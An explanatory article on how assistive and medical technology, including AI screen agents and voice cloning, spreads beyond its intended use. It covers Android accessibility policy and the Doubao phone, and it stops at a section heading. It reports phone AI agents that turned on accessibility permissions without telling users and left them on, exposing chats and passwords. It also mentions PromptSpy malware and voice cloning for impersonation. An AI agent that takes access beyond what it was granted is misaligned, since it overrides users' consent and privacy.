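# How assistive and medical AI comes to be put to general use

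## What intended use means and how use changes after release

Assistive technology means products that help disabled people do things that their disability makes hard. Other people have long found uses for these products too. In 1898 Miller Reese Hutchison, later chief engineer of Edison Laboratories, built a portable amplifier for a college friend using a carbon transmitter, a telephone part in which a weak speech signal controls a larger current. This amplifier led to the akouphone, the first dedicated electric hearing aid. *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization* (Mills, 2011) describes how Hutchison afterwards ran long wires from a later model, the Acousticon, and installed it as an intercom in the House of Representatives.

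Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are likewise first made for disabled people, patients or clinicians, and then spread to other users. Software makes this easy. Hutchison had to string wires, but a program that reads a screen aloud, copies a voice or writes up a doctor's visit can reach a new kind of user through a download or a change of settings, sometimes without its maker noticing. Some of these new uses plainly help people, some plainly harm them, and people still disagree about many others.

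### The parts of an intended use

A product's intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which its maker offers it. The term in UK and EU law is "intended purpose", and regulators attach duties to it. A description of software's intended use should also list the product's powers, meaning what it can read, decide or do before a person steps in.

The parts of a program's intended use can change separately. Suppose a company sells a program that analyses the sound of a patient's cough and estimates whether the patient has pneumonia. The users are nurses, the purpose is to choose whom to send for an X-ray, the setting is a hospital clinic, and the program's only power is to show a result on a screen. If the company puts the same program into a phone app for the public, the users and the setting change. If an employer runs it on workers' coughs to decide who may come in, the purpose changes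 as well. If the clinic lets the program book X-rays by itself, its powers grow but the users, purpose and setting stay the same.

Off-label use is the use of a medical product outside its intended use. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since doctors often prescribe drugs off-label for good reasons, but the off-label user lacks the maker's evidence for that use. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, argues that the American legal system does not yet support the proper use of AI devices, and doubts that nonbinding guidance is the right way to address off-label use. Other writers had looked at approval before sale or at liability. Repurposing is a broader term that applies to products of every kind. It means putting a system, or the model or interface inside it, to a use other than its intended one, regardless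 of who does so.

### Why evidence does not travel

Evidence of safety applies only to the use that somebody tested.

Suppose the company tried its cough program in clinics and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people (here, people without pneumonia) whom it correctly clears. Neither figure answers the question that a nurse or a phone owner actually has, which is how likely a positive result is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, and it depends on a third number, the prevalence, which is the share of the people tested who are ill:

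positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Counting heads makes the formula easier to follow.

| Of 1,000 people tested | Clinic, 20% ill | General public, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 180 | 9 |
| Ill, negative result | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy, positive result | 80 | 99 |
| Healthy, negative result | 720 | 891 |
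| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| Negative results that are right | 720 of 740 (97%) | 891 of 892 (99.9%) |

A positive result from the app is right 69% of the time in the clinic but only 8% of the time among the public, where eleven of every twelve people it flags are healthy. The program is the same, but a much smaller share of the public is ill, so more of the positive results are false. To get back to 69% with the same sensitivity, the company would have to raise the app's specificity from 90% to about 99.6%. A negative result is more reliable among the public, but the gain is small because a member of the public already has a 99% chance of being healthy before taking the test.

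These calculations also favor the app, because they assume its sensitivity and specificity are the same outside the clinic. People who go to a clinic are often sicker than people with the same disease who stay at home, and mild cases tend to be harder to detect. A phone in a noisy kitchen may also record a cough less well than the clinic's microphone did. A company would have to test the app on members of the public to know how well it works for them.

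### Changes in users and changes in purpose

The move from clinic to phone is a population shift, which is a change after release in who uses a system. A goal shift is a change after release in what people use a system for, even if the users stay the same. Suppose the nurses in the original clinic start giving antibiotics to patients who test positive instead of sending them for an X-ray. The predictive value is still 69%, but the other 31% of patients who test positive now get an unnecessary course of drugs rather than an unnecessary X-ray.

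A population shift can change how often the system is right, while a goal shift can change the consequences of an error even if the error rate stays the same. A goal shift can also lead to people using the system to answer a question it was never tested on, as the employer with the coughing workers does. Goal shifts are harder to see from outside, because a maker that counts its customers will notice many new ones but not a change in what existing customers use the product for. The two shifts often happen together, as with the Acousticon in the House of Representatives, which had both new users and a new purpose.

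### Who changes the use

Four kinds of agent bring about these shifts, the first being users themselves. In 1950 David Mudgett, a former teacher at the Illinois School for the Deaf who had been deaf since age seven, wrote to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about his bone-conduction hearing aids, which work by vibrating the skull. He often held them in his hands instead, to feel the breaks and accents in speech and sometimes just to enjoy the sounds around him. His letter, quoted in *On Disability and Cybernetics* (Mills, 2011), describes a goal shift without a population shift.

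The maker can also change the use, as Hutchison did with his own hearing aid, or other developers can build something else around a part of the product. Parts of commercial products can likewise be reused in assistive devices. In the 1920s Homer Dudley of the telephone company AT&T designed the vocoder, a device that splits speech into frequency bands and keeps only a measure of the strength of each, hoping to fit more calls through a transatlantic cable. In 1948 Jerome Wiesner of MIT returned from a visit to AT&T's Bell Laboratories with a plan to use the vocoder's analyser in a "hearing glove", which would deliver speech to a deaf person's fingers as vibration. Mills reports that the glove never conveyed words adequately and that the project ended in 1951.

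The remaining agents are attackers, who want something that the maker and the rightful users would refuse them, such as a copy of a person's voice to deceive that person's bank.

It matters which agent changes a product's use because each responds to different things. A warning on the label may reach a user who reads it. A regulator can hold a maker to its own statement of intended use. Other developers may never see the label, but they need access to the component, and the maker can set terms for that access. An attacker will ignore both labels and terms, so the maker can only limit what the product is able to do. Screen readers, cloned voices, systems that read faces, speech implants, clinical assistants and medical note-taking can all be sorted in the same way, by whether the users, the goals or both changed, which agent changed them, and whether the result was beneficial, harmful or disputed.

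### Curb cuts

People who write about disability disagree over whether general uptake is good for the people who needed the product first. The optimistic account, the curb-cut effect, is named after the small ramp at the edge of a sidewalk that lets wheelchairs roll into the street. In *The Curb-Cut Effect*, Angela Glover Blackwell (2017) describes how Michael Pachovas and a few friends, who all used wheelchairs, poured cement against a curb in Berkeley, California, one evening in the early 1970s. Kalamazoo, Michigan, had had a curb cut since 1945, but after disabled activists pressed Berkeley into installing its first official one in 1972, hundreds and then hundreds of thousands followed. In 1990 the Americans with Disabilities Act required them by law.

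Parents with strollers, workers with carts and travellers with luggage all headed straight for curb cuts. Blackwell cites a study at a shopping mall in Sarasota, Florida, in which nine out of ten "unencumbered pedestrians", people with nothing to push or pull, went out of their way to use one. She argues against the suspicion that helping one group must come at the expense of another, and extends the argument to bicycle lanes and to the 1944 law that sent American veterans to college. The law fits her argument less neatly than curb cuts do because, as she says herself, it left local governments to allocate the money, and Black veterans got much less of it.

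The usual example from media is captions, which broadcasters and film-makers added for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. Hearing people now use them too, to follow mumbled dialogue or to watch in noisy places. *Day 8 The Curb Cut Effect* (2024), from the University of Texas Medical Branch, reports that 60 to 80% of people regularly watch with captions, but does not name the studies behind the figure.

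Supporters of the curb-cut view often add that a feature gets cheaper and better as it spreads, because a large market can pay for improvements that a small one could not. The history of the hearing aid only partly supports this. The Computer History Museum identifies a Sonotone hearing aid of December 1952 as the first commercial product to use transistors, five years after Bell Laboratories first demonstrated one. According to Mills, hearing-aid users were also the first consumer market for printed circuits and integrated circuits. Manufacturers could try costly new parts in hearing aids because the devices were already a luxury, and because people who feared the stigma of deafness would pay for anything smaller. These parts later transformed electronics for everyone. But hearing aids themselves stayed overpriced, and the first digital models were many times larger than analog ones, so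 the people who had paid for the early versions waited a long time to benefit.

### Assistive pretexts

In the interview Mulvin, *Talking it Out*, Mills describes some of this history more harshly as an "assistive pretext", in which developers use disability to justify research funding or provide a test market for a technology they ultimately direct elsewhere. She distinguishes this from two related patterns. In "cross-purpose collaboration", a disability group and a firm work on the same project with different and often conflicting aims. In "technology removal", outsiders appropriate devices or techniques that disabled people developed, and the originators lose influence over the product and credit for it. Friedner and Helmreich, in *Sound Studies Meets Deaf Studies*, make the complaint about pretexts more bluntly, saying that deaf people served as guinea pigs for work that mainly benefited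 hearing people.

Her chief example is the sound spectrograph, a by-product of the vocoder. *The Sound Spectrograph* (Koenig, Dunn and Lacy, 1946) describes the Bell Laboratories machine. The spectrograph recorded 2.4 seconds of sound on a loop of magnetic tape and played the loop repeatedly while an analyser stepped through the frequencies. On each pass, a stylus marked paper on a revolving drum, darker where the sound was stronger. The finished sheet showed time along one axis and frequency along the other, so a trained reader could pick out the resonances of a spoken vowel.

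Deaf people were part of this work from early on. Before engineers turned to paper, they built solid models of speech by stacking profiles of some 200 frequency bands, and they chose to model the words "visual telephony for the deaf". In November 1945 the laboratories gave a public demonstration in which a deaf student used the images to correct his speech. Papers Past's *Deaf Enabled to “See” Words* (1945), a newspaper report of the event, raised the possibility of a telephone on which deaf people could see the other speaker's words. According to Koenig and colleagues, the machine had by then received an official rating as a war project "because of its military interest", and this led to the self-contained model.

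Later uses of spectrograms had little to do with deaf callers. Spectrograms influenced information theory, the mathematics of coding messages efficiently, by suggesting how much of a speech signal a telephone company could discard without a listener noticing. Mills argues in *Deaf Jam* (2010) that some of the best evidence on this point was that deaf people could read spectrograms. Li and Mills recount in *Vocal Features* (2019) that "voiceprint" identification, which claimed to recognise a speaker from a spectrogram, won legal and commercial success in the 1960s before scientists discredited it. Machine speech recognition grew out of the same collections of spectrograms.

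Mills has a stronger case for the word "pretext" if it refers to results rather than motives. Deaf people gave the engineers a reason for the work and evidence of its success, and the engineers soon turned to applications that paid better. But the engineers' own paper does not show that they were insincere about deaf users, and the war is an adequate explanation for their change of priorities. The device also had faults as an aid. Wiesner, who wanted to build something better for deaf people, objected that it was not portable and that it occupied the user's eyes.

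The ramp and the spectrograph differ in a way that matters for software. Wheelchair users can still use a curb cut when people with strollers use it too, but a laboratory can take a technique to another market and leave its first users with only a demonstration. *The New Republic*'s *How Disabled People Get Exploited to Build the Technology of War* makes a similar charge about Revolutionizing Prosthetics, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, whose technology was used in small robots that handle unexploded ordnance. Bomb disposal saves lives and limbs, so the new use is hardly objectionable in itself. The article's complaint is that military uses arrived before the help that had justified the invention.

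## Screen-reader interfaces used by AI agents

A screen reader is a program that turns the contents of a screen into speech or Braille so that a blind person can use a computer or phone. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) lists four of the best known: NVDA and JAWS on Windows, VoiceOver on Apple devices, and TalkBack on Android. These programs work mainly from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen, rather than the image a sighted person sees. AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps by acting on software or the world, now use the accessibility tree too, mostly on behalf of people who can see.

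### How a screen reader handles a button

The accessibility tree has an entry for each element on the screen, such as a heading, text box or button, and the entries are nested in the same way as the elements. Each entry gives the element's role (what kind of thing it is), name (the label a screen-reader user hears) and state (such as whether it is ticked, selected or greyed out). It usually also gives the element's position and the actions it supports. The operating system's ready-made buttons come with most of this information, but developers who draw a custom button have to write its entry themselves, and many never do.

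Suppose a blind woman is paying an electricity bill in a phone app with a "Pay" button at the bottom of the screen.

1. The app publishes its tree. The button's entry has the role "button", the name "Pay" and the state "disabled", because she has not yet chosen a card.
2. She swipes to the button. The phone sends the screen reader an event, which is a short notice that something has happened, in this case that the focus has moved. The reader looks up the entry and speaks it: "Pay, button, disabled."
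3. She goes back and chooses a card. The app changes the button's state to enabled, and another event notifies the reader.
4. She returns to the button, hears "Pay, button" and double-taps. The reader triggers the button's own press action, and the app runs the same code as it would for a sighted person's tap.
5. A dialog opens, the reader receives an event for that too, and she hears that the payment has gone through.

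Suppose a sighted man tells an AI agent to pay the same bill. The agent's software fetches the tree and writes it out as text, with a line for each element, such as "B7, button, Pay, disabled". A language model processes the text and outputs an action, choosing a card. The software carries out the action and fetches the tree again. B7 is now enabled, so the model outputs an action to press it, and the software triggers the same press action that the blind woman's screen reader did. The software then fetches the tree again to check that the dialog opened.

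The woman heard the amount before she pressed the button and would have stopped if it had been ten times her usual bill, whereas the man may not have looked at it. A screen reader reports what is on the screen and relays a person's choice, while an agent makes some of the choices itself. The interface's users and purpose have both changed because other developers found the accessibility tree useful and could use it unaltered.

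### Trees and screenshots

An agent can also work from screenshots, with the model estimating the coordinates of the thing it needs and sending a click there. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether the word belongs to a working button, whether that button has its own press action, or what change on the screen would confirm that the press succeeded. When a click fails, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the model chose the wrong target, got the coordinates wrong or acted on a screen that had already changed.

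Every major platform provides a tree of screen elements that an agent can read instead of a screenshot. On Windows, the interface is Microsoft's UI Automation. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) describes it as a single tree rooted at the desktop, with each application's window as a branch. Software can also ask Windows which element lies under a given point on the screen. Macs have an equivalent. Web browsers build a tree from each page's code, using a vocabulary of roles and states called ARIA that the World Wide Web Consortium maintains. On Android, an app reaches the tree through an accessibility service, a component that can read other apps' screens and act in them with the user's permission. A tree's text usually takes less computation for a model to process than a picture, though trees can be large. In a Zoom scheduling task that Liu and colleagues recorded, the agent had 52 candidate elements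 to choose from at the start and 468 once the date picker was open. Ramineni and colleagues describe a web agent whose developers cut the tree off at a fixed length to fit the model's limits, which risks removing the button that the task needs.

Agents fall back on screenshots where the tree is missing or wrong. A video editor's timeline, a drawing canvas or a remote desktop often appears in the tree as one large blank element. Liu and colleagues report that some ordinary controls in the messaging app WeChat have usable entries, but agents often have to read chat timelines and profile cards from the picture. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) cites earlier studies that found at least one error in the descriptions of more than 90% of iOS screens, Android screens and web pages, and many had dozens. A single unlabelled icon counts as an error, so the figure does not show how many of them are unusable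 with a screen reader.

Bigham notes that Apple does not let outside developers use the iOS interfaces for this kind of control, and some researchers have found that fetching an accessibility tree slows down tasks with many steps. Meanwhile, models have become good at reading images. Bigham reports that the open model Qwen3-VL scored 94.5 on ScreenSpot, a test of finding a described element in a screenshot, which leaves little room for improvement on that test. His own toolkit does not use the tree. It uses less than $30 of hardware to capture a device's video output and imitate a mouse and keyboard, so the device needs no special software.

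### What the 2026 prototypes built and measured

Liu and colleagues' system, Tactile, combines both methods. It is an open-source layer between an agent and a Mac, with early support for Windows. At each step, it first looks for the element in the accessibility tree and uses the element's own press action if there is one. If that doesn't work, it looks for visible text to click. If that also fails, the model works from an image of the screen. After each action, Tactile checks the screen again and records what it found and did.

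Liu and colleagues tested it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on desktop tasks in the style of the macOSWorld benchmark. They counted a task as a success if the agent finished it within 100 steps.

| Codex's success rate | Without Tactile | With Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Tasks in apps with useful trees | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Tasks where the tree was missing or unreliable | 27.8% | 33.3% |

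The gain is larger where the tree is better, as one would expect if the labels caused it. But the samples are small. The percentages fit a set of about 150 tasks, 36 of them with poor trees, so the improvement on the bottom row would be two extra tasks. Codex also did much better in apps with useful trees before it had Tactile, perhaps because those apps are simpler.

A further comparison tested four agents on 96 tasks. With Tactile, Codex's score rose from 38.5% to 50.0%, Claude Code's from 33.3% to 43.8%, OpenCode's from 33.3% to 40.6% and Goose's from 41.7% to 43.8%. These figures overstate Tactile's benefit because the "with" score takes the best result for each task from three settings, one of which is the run without Tactile, so it can never be lower than the score without Tactile. An agent that completes a task half the time will succeed at least once in three independent tries 88%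 of the time, even if the added tool does nothing. Liu and colleagues call the score an upper bound, and the single comparison with Codex is better evidence.

LUMOS, Thota's prototype for Windows, relies more heavily on the accessibility tree. It reduces a window to a short list of elements, so that Notepad's writing area, for example, becomes element A2 with its role, current text and position. The model chooses one action at a time from a small set and must check the new state before acting again. An agent also needs more than a good description of the screen. In Thota's logs, early versions typed the user's instruction into Notepad instead of carrying it out, or added corrected text after the faulty text. Thota therefore gave the model one action for replacing text and another for declaring the task finished. The user must confirm before LUMOS sends an email or deletes data. The demonstrations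 are modest (writing in Notepad, finding Outlook through Windows Search), and the paper proposes comparing trees with screenshots but reports no benchmark results.

Ramineni and colleagues address a different problem. Each platform describes its screens in its own way, so developers must write a new connection for every one. They propose adding a common format on top, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. An adapter for each platform would translate its tree into ARIA's vocabulary. An agent could then use the same commands on every platform to request part of the tree, search it, read an element, move the focus or activate a control. They have not built this system. They compare approaches by rating each low, medium or high based on other people's papers, and they acknowledge that a common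 format would neither speed up a slow interface nor supply a missing label.

Unlike Tactile and LUMOS, the MCP proposal is meant primarily for disabled users. It includes a stored profile of each user's needs, such as how much detail to read aloud, how large a target must be for someone with limited movement, and when to ask before an irreversible step. The profile would be available on all of the user's devices, so they wouldn't have to set it up again on each one, but it would also disclose their impairments to any agent that could fetch it.

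### Whether agents improve labels for disabled people

Liu and colleagues argue that a button without a readable name causes trouble for blind people and agents alike, so a company that fixes its labels to attract agents also helps its blind customers. This is similar to the curb-cut effect, in which ramps made for wheelchair users also help people pushing strollers. The argument is plausible because disabled people have had trouble getting companies to label their apps, and a shop that loses sales when agents cannot find the "Pay" button has a commercial reason to add the labels it should already have.

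None of these researchers has measured whether labels have improved. The incentive to improve them may also not last, because it depends on agents needing the accessibility tree. As models get better at reading screenshots, companies will have less reason to add missing labels. Agents and people also need somewhat different things from an interface. An agent can cope with a long technical label that a person would tire of hearing repeatedly, and it can jump to any element, whereas someone listening to a page depends on a sensible order. A company could also write labels to influence agents, just as some website owners have stuffed image descriptions with search terms, and blind users would then hear the advertising.

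A more serious risk is that companies that don't want agents using their apps will hide the accessibility tree, which also hides it from screen readers. Android partly addresses this by letting developers mark part of a screen as sensitive. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), Android then hides that part from any app that has accessibility permission but hasn't declared itself an accessibility tool. Declared screen readers can still read it. Google rejects apps that make this declaration falsely from its store, and blocks them on users' phones with its malware scanner.

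The technology that reads screenshots also brings some benefit to disabled people. Apple has used computer vision since iOS 14 to help VoiceOver identify unlabelled elements. One of Bigham's prototypes uses a picture of an inaccessible screen to rebuild it as a labelled web page on another computer, then passes the user's clicks back to the original device, so that blind people can use the screen reader they prefer. Such tools help people whom developers have neglected, but they also make the neglect easier to tolerate. A user deciding whether to press "Pay" can rely less on a label guessed from a picture than on one the developer wrote.

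Training AI on accessibility work also raises a question of credit. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, quotes Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, who observes that AI models have learned from the image and video descriptions that people wrote for accessibility. By collecting these descriptions along with the pictures, Zhu writes, "AI enjoys a free lunch."

### How Android's accessibility service spread to other apps

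On Android, developers had put the interface to other uses long before AI agents arrived. An accessibility service receives events when the user taps something or opens a window, and it can act in any app. That made it attractive to developers whose products had to work across apps, which Android otherwise makes difficult. heise online's *Android 17* cites the password manager Bitwarden, which used the service to find password fields, as well as the automation app Tasker and some launchers, which replace the phone's home screen. Many people, some of them disabled, found these apps useful.

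Permission to read every screen and press every button is useful to attackers as well as to password managers, and banking malware has used it to steal login details. In February 2026 researchers reported PromptSpy, Android malware that also uses a language model, Google's Gemini. The OECD's *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes it as an incident and not just a hazard, but also describes it as a proof of concept with limited evidence of deployment. PromptSpy is therefore not evidence that many people have lost money to malware that includes an AI model.

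In 2017, Google threatened to remove apps from its Play Store if they used Android's Accessibility Service for anything but helping disabled people. According to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*, developers with legitimate apps protested and Google backed down. Nine years later, heise online found no sign that Google had ever carried out the threat.

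Google's second attempt, in 2021, relied on declarations. XDA Developers reported that the policy would take effect on 15 October, but Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* gives 3 November for the new form. From then on, developers of apps built for Android 12 had to tell Google why their apps needed the service and get approval. Only apps designed to help disabled people could declare themselves accessibility tools. Google's examples are screen readers, Braille systems, and switch or voice input for people who cannot easily use a touchscreen. It lists antivirus software, automation tools, assistants, monitoring apps, cleaners, password managers and launchers as apps that do not qualify.

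Apps on that list could keep using the service if they told users on a separate screen what data they collected through it and why, and got their consent. Declared accessibility tools were exempt. Google also requires developers to resubmit the form if their app starts using the service differently. This is a direct attempt to catch a goal shift, but it depends on developers reporting the change.

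### Google Play's rule on autonomous apps

The 2021 policy was not written with AI agents in mind. Google announced in the *Preview* of its permissions policy that from 28 January 2026 an app may not use the accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google presents this as a clarification of existing rules, and argues that such an app could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, or act without the user's knowledge or consent. Developers must also use a narrower interface wherever one would be sufficient.

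An app may still run fixed automation, following a script written by a person in which a given trigger always produces the same action, as long as the purpose is narrow and clear to the user. For example, an app could press "Pay" on the first of every month if its user had set it up to do so, but it could not take the instruction "sort out my bills" and decide for itself which bills to pay, in what order and from which account.

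Google Play makes an exception for verified accessibility tools, which may plan and act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping disabled people. An agent that pays bills for people who cannot use their hands could therefore be allowed, while an otherwise identical agent for busy people would not be. Google says that a voice-activated assistant for the general public does not qualify, even though it would help people with motor impairments in some situations. Developers must name the tool's target users and the disabilities it serves, and send Google a video of it in use.

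The rule depends on a product's intended use, not on each user's needs. This makes it easier to enforce, because Google can read a store description but cannot assess the disabilities of everyone who installs an app, and few people would want it to. But the rule disadvantages some disabled people. A general assistant that his family also uses may suit a man with a tremor best, but the rule stops that assistant from operating his other apps through the accessibility service. People without disabilities can still install an exempt tool, because the exemption does not restrict who may use it. If such a tool became popular with the general public, it would go through a population shift, and Google would have to judge whether the tool's primary purpose was still to help disabled people.

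### Android 17's block

Google Play's rule applies to what developers may offer in the store. Android 17 adds a block on the phone itself, which denies accessibility permission to apps that are not accessibility tools, but only if the user has turned on Advanced Protection, an optional mode that combines Android's strictest security settings. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a March 2026 test in which a phone with the mode on refused the permission to dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating bubble. A phone with the previous version of Android still allowed it. If an app covered by the block already has the permission when the user turns the mode on, Android takes it away.

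The finished version of Android 17 kept the block. *Android 17 is here* (McCullough, 2026) announced the release on 16 June 2026, and Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* lists the restriction of accessibility services to "verified accessibility tools" among the mode's effects.

Users of automation apps and some launchers lose features, as Android Authority expected, and so do users of some security software. Bitdefender, an antivirus maker, reports that its Web Protection, Chat Protection and App Anomaly Detection cannot work while Advanced Protection is on. All three rely on accessibility permission, and Google lists antivirus software among the apps that do not qualify as accessibility tools. Bitdefender tells customers that they must choose between Advanced Protection and these features, and says it is looking for another way to provide them. The mode's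 protections cannot be turned off individually, so a user who wants Bitdefender's features back has to turn off all of the phone's device protection, including the safeguards against theft.

The block should change nothing for most screen-reader users, and it may help them, since malware with accessibility permission can read their screens too. People who rely on an app that Google has not verified as an accessibility tool are at risk, such as someone with limited hand movement who might have set up an automation app to replace twenty taps with one. Advanced Protection also blocks installing apps from unknown sources, which would keep out a small assistive app that a volunteer distributes from a website. These users can leave the mode off, but then they have weaker protection than other people because of their disability.

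### The Doubao phone

Google's store rules have little effect in China, where the government blocks Google's services and phone makers run their own app stores. Phone makers there also used the accessibility service for their agents. Sacks describes how the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank attached to a Chinese media group, studied six smartphones with AI agents. The agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying the user, and could then see chat logs and bank card passwords. Some phones switched the permission off after the task, while others turned it on to book a ride and left it on.

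The best-known Chinese agent used screenshots and a system permission instead of the accessibility service. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with an agent from ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. The permission, called INJECT_EVENTS, allows software to send taps to any app as if a finger had made them. Ordinary apps cannot obtain it, and Doubao had it only because ZTE, which controls the phone's software, granted it. ByteDance stated that the agent used the permission only with the user's explicit consent.

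App owners objected despite the user's consent. Within days, as Sacks recounts, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay had blocked the phone, and WeChat stopped working properly on it. Banks complained that they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's, which undermines their fraud checks. Users also worried after a video showed a bank balance from the phone appearing on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the phone sent pictures of the screen to ByteDance's servers for each step of a task, but that the company did not store them there or train models on them.

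Defenders of the phone attributed these objections to commercial self-interest, since customers no longer look at an app's advertisements when an agent operates it for them. Both explanations can be true, and they are hard for outsiders to separate. Sacks counts WeChat among the apps that blocked the phone, but Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* reports that a WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might have been responsible.

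ByteDance responded by giving app developers a formal way to refuse automation. On 14 September 2026 it launched a consumer version of the assistant, in which operating other apps is only a beta feature, according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026). At the same time it introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers declare what the agent may do in their apps. *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that a developer can forbid all automation or only certain parts of it, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. Yicai Global adds that the permissions can differ from page to page, so a shop could let the agent search its catalogue but not press the "Pay" button.

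For the first 30 days, the agent could use other companies' apps only if those companies had agreed. A reporter for 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) tried the Nubia NaviX Ultra on its first day of sale and could not get the agent to post, shop or order food in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao, though it readily used ByteDance's own apps. After the 30 days, ByteDance began letting the agent use apps whose companies had not replied, with the degree of access depending on each app's level of risk. Companies that object now have to tell ByteDance.

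By 15 October 2026 the list of refusals had 151 apps, according to Yicai Global, including 65 connected with WeChat's owner Tencent, 23 with Alibaba, 14 with the video company Kuaishou and 11 with the delivery company Meituan. These four groups account for three-quarters of the list. It also includes two large banks, the three main telephone companies and several rival AI apps, among them DeepSeek and Kimi. The list gives no reasons for the refusals, but the inclusion of the banks fits the security explanation, while that of the rival chatbots fits the commercial one better.

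SAEP's terms depend on the app, the page and the action, not on who is using the phone, so a blind person who wanted Doubao to operate WeChat would get the same refusal as anyone else. Google's rule for the accessibility service exempts disabled people's tools, but the published accounts of SAEP mention no such exemption.

### AppFunctions

AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16, gives agents more limited access to apps. An app's developer decides which functions to offer agents, writes them and registers them with the phone. An electricity company's app, for example, might offer a function that pays a bill, given an account number and an amount. An assistant with the necessary system permission can look up the function and call it, and the app makes the payment and returns the result. This works much as MCP does for other software. Because the agent does not see the screen,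 it cannot press the wrong button or read a message that happens to be open. The developer can also have the app ask the user to confirm the amount.

An agent can use this route only where developers have built it. According to Sacks, Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones rely mainly on similar access granted by about 200 leading apps, but Samsung is also developing a fallback that reads the screen and imitates a user's taps. McCullough described Android 17 as the start of a "transition to an intelligence system", with apps at its centre. If most agents use functions instead of screens, Google will find it easier to reserve the accessibility service for disabled people, and fewer agents will have a reason to ask for access to everything a phone displays.

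This would weaken the hope that agents will lead to better labels. A company that has given agents a function for paying bills will not lose their business if its "Pay" button is unlabelled, and only people who use screen readers will still need the label.

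## Voice cloning for people who have lost their speech

People who talk through a computer often want it to sound like them. Voice banking lets people prepare for this before an illness takes their speech. They record a set list of sentences, and a company uses the recordings to build a synthetic voice for a communication aid, a device or app that speaks what its user types or selects. Many people who bank their voices have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease (MND) that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those used for speech.

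Voice cloning is the broader term for making a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice. The person does not have to read a script, be ill, or even know about the copy.

### From banked sentences to a short sample

At a conference in 2002, the speech scientist Rupal Patel noticed a little girl and a grown man chatting in the same computerised voice, because their devices offered only a few voices. As Posner recounts in *Giving voice to the voiceless*, Patel's team at Northeastern University set out to build individual voices using concatenative synthesis, which joins pieces of recorded speech into new words. The method needs more audio than someone with a speech impairment can supply, so the team blended the sounds the person could still make with recordings of a volunteer of similar age and accent. One voice cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

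Newer systems need far less from each person because they have already learned from many other speakers. They work roughly as follows.

1. Developers train a text-to-speech model on recordings paired with transcripts. The model learns which sounds are likely for a given text, and how they vary with voice, accent and speaking style.
2. Someone supplies a short recording of the person. The software turns it into a numerical description of the voice, covering such things as its resonances, its rhythm and the way its pitch rises and falls.
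3. Someone types a sentence. The model generates speech for that sentence, and the numerical description steers the result towards the person's voice.

The cloning company ElevenLabs stresses that the system captures a representation of a voice rather than a recording, so a clone can speak words that the person never said. OpenAI's Voice Engine generates the speech by diffusion, starting with random noise and gradually removing it until the sound closely matches how the person would have spoken the text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model needs only a 15-second sample and its transcript, with no further training on the speaker. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) likened the sample to a chatbot prompt. ElevenLabs also makes "instant" clones from a short sample, but it takes three to six hours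 to train its model further for each "professional" clone, for which it recommends at least half an hour of audio.

*Voice banking services* (2025), a comparison chart from the MND Association, a British charity, shows how much the recording requirements vary. ElevenLabs' instant clone needs 30 seconds of any speech, Acapela needs 50 phrases, which take about ten minutes to read, and SpeakUnique needs 125 sentences or two minutes of existing audio. The chart lists 150 phrases for Apple's Personal Voice, a feature of iPhones, iPads and Macs. The version in iOS 26, Apple's 2025 iPhone software, needs only ten, according to the feature list that 9to5Mac quotes, but the lower number may not apply to older phones. In a forum post, *interesting observation with personal voice if non-ai enabled phone is used* (Karok, 2025), the owner of an iPhone 14 Pro Max reported that it still required 150.

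Banked voices still have some advantages over clones. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *FAQs* advise people with ALS to make both if they can. A traditional banked voice sounds flatter than an ElevenLabs clone, but it runs on the communication aid itself, while the clone needs an internet connection. ElevenLabs also does not let users export their clones, so users depend on the company to keep providing the service.

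Needing less audio matters most to people who lost their speech before they thought to record it. ElevenLabs' *Expanding access* links to the story of Sarah Ezekiel, whose children heard her old voice again after the company rebuilt it from eight seconds of sound on a VHS tape. Researchers have also used old recordings to let brain implants play speech in a patient's former voice. But needing less audio also helps impersonators. Anyone asked to read 150 set phrases would wonder why, whereas a few seconds of speech can be taken from almost anyone's voicemail greeting or holiday video.

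### Alexis Bogan and Voice Engine

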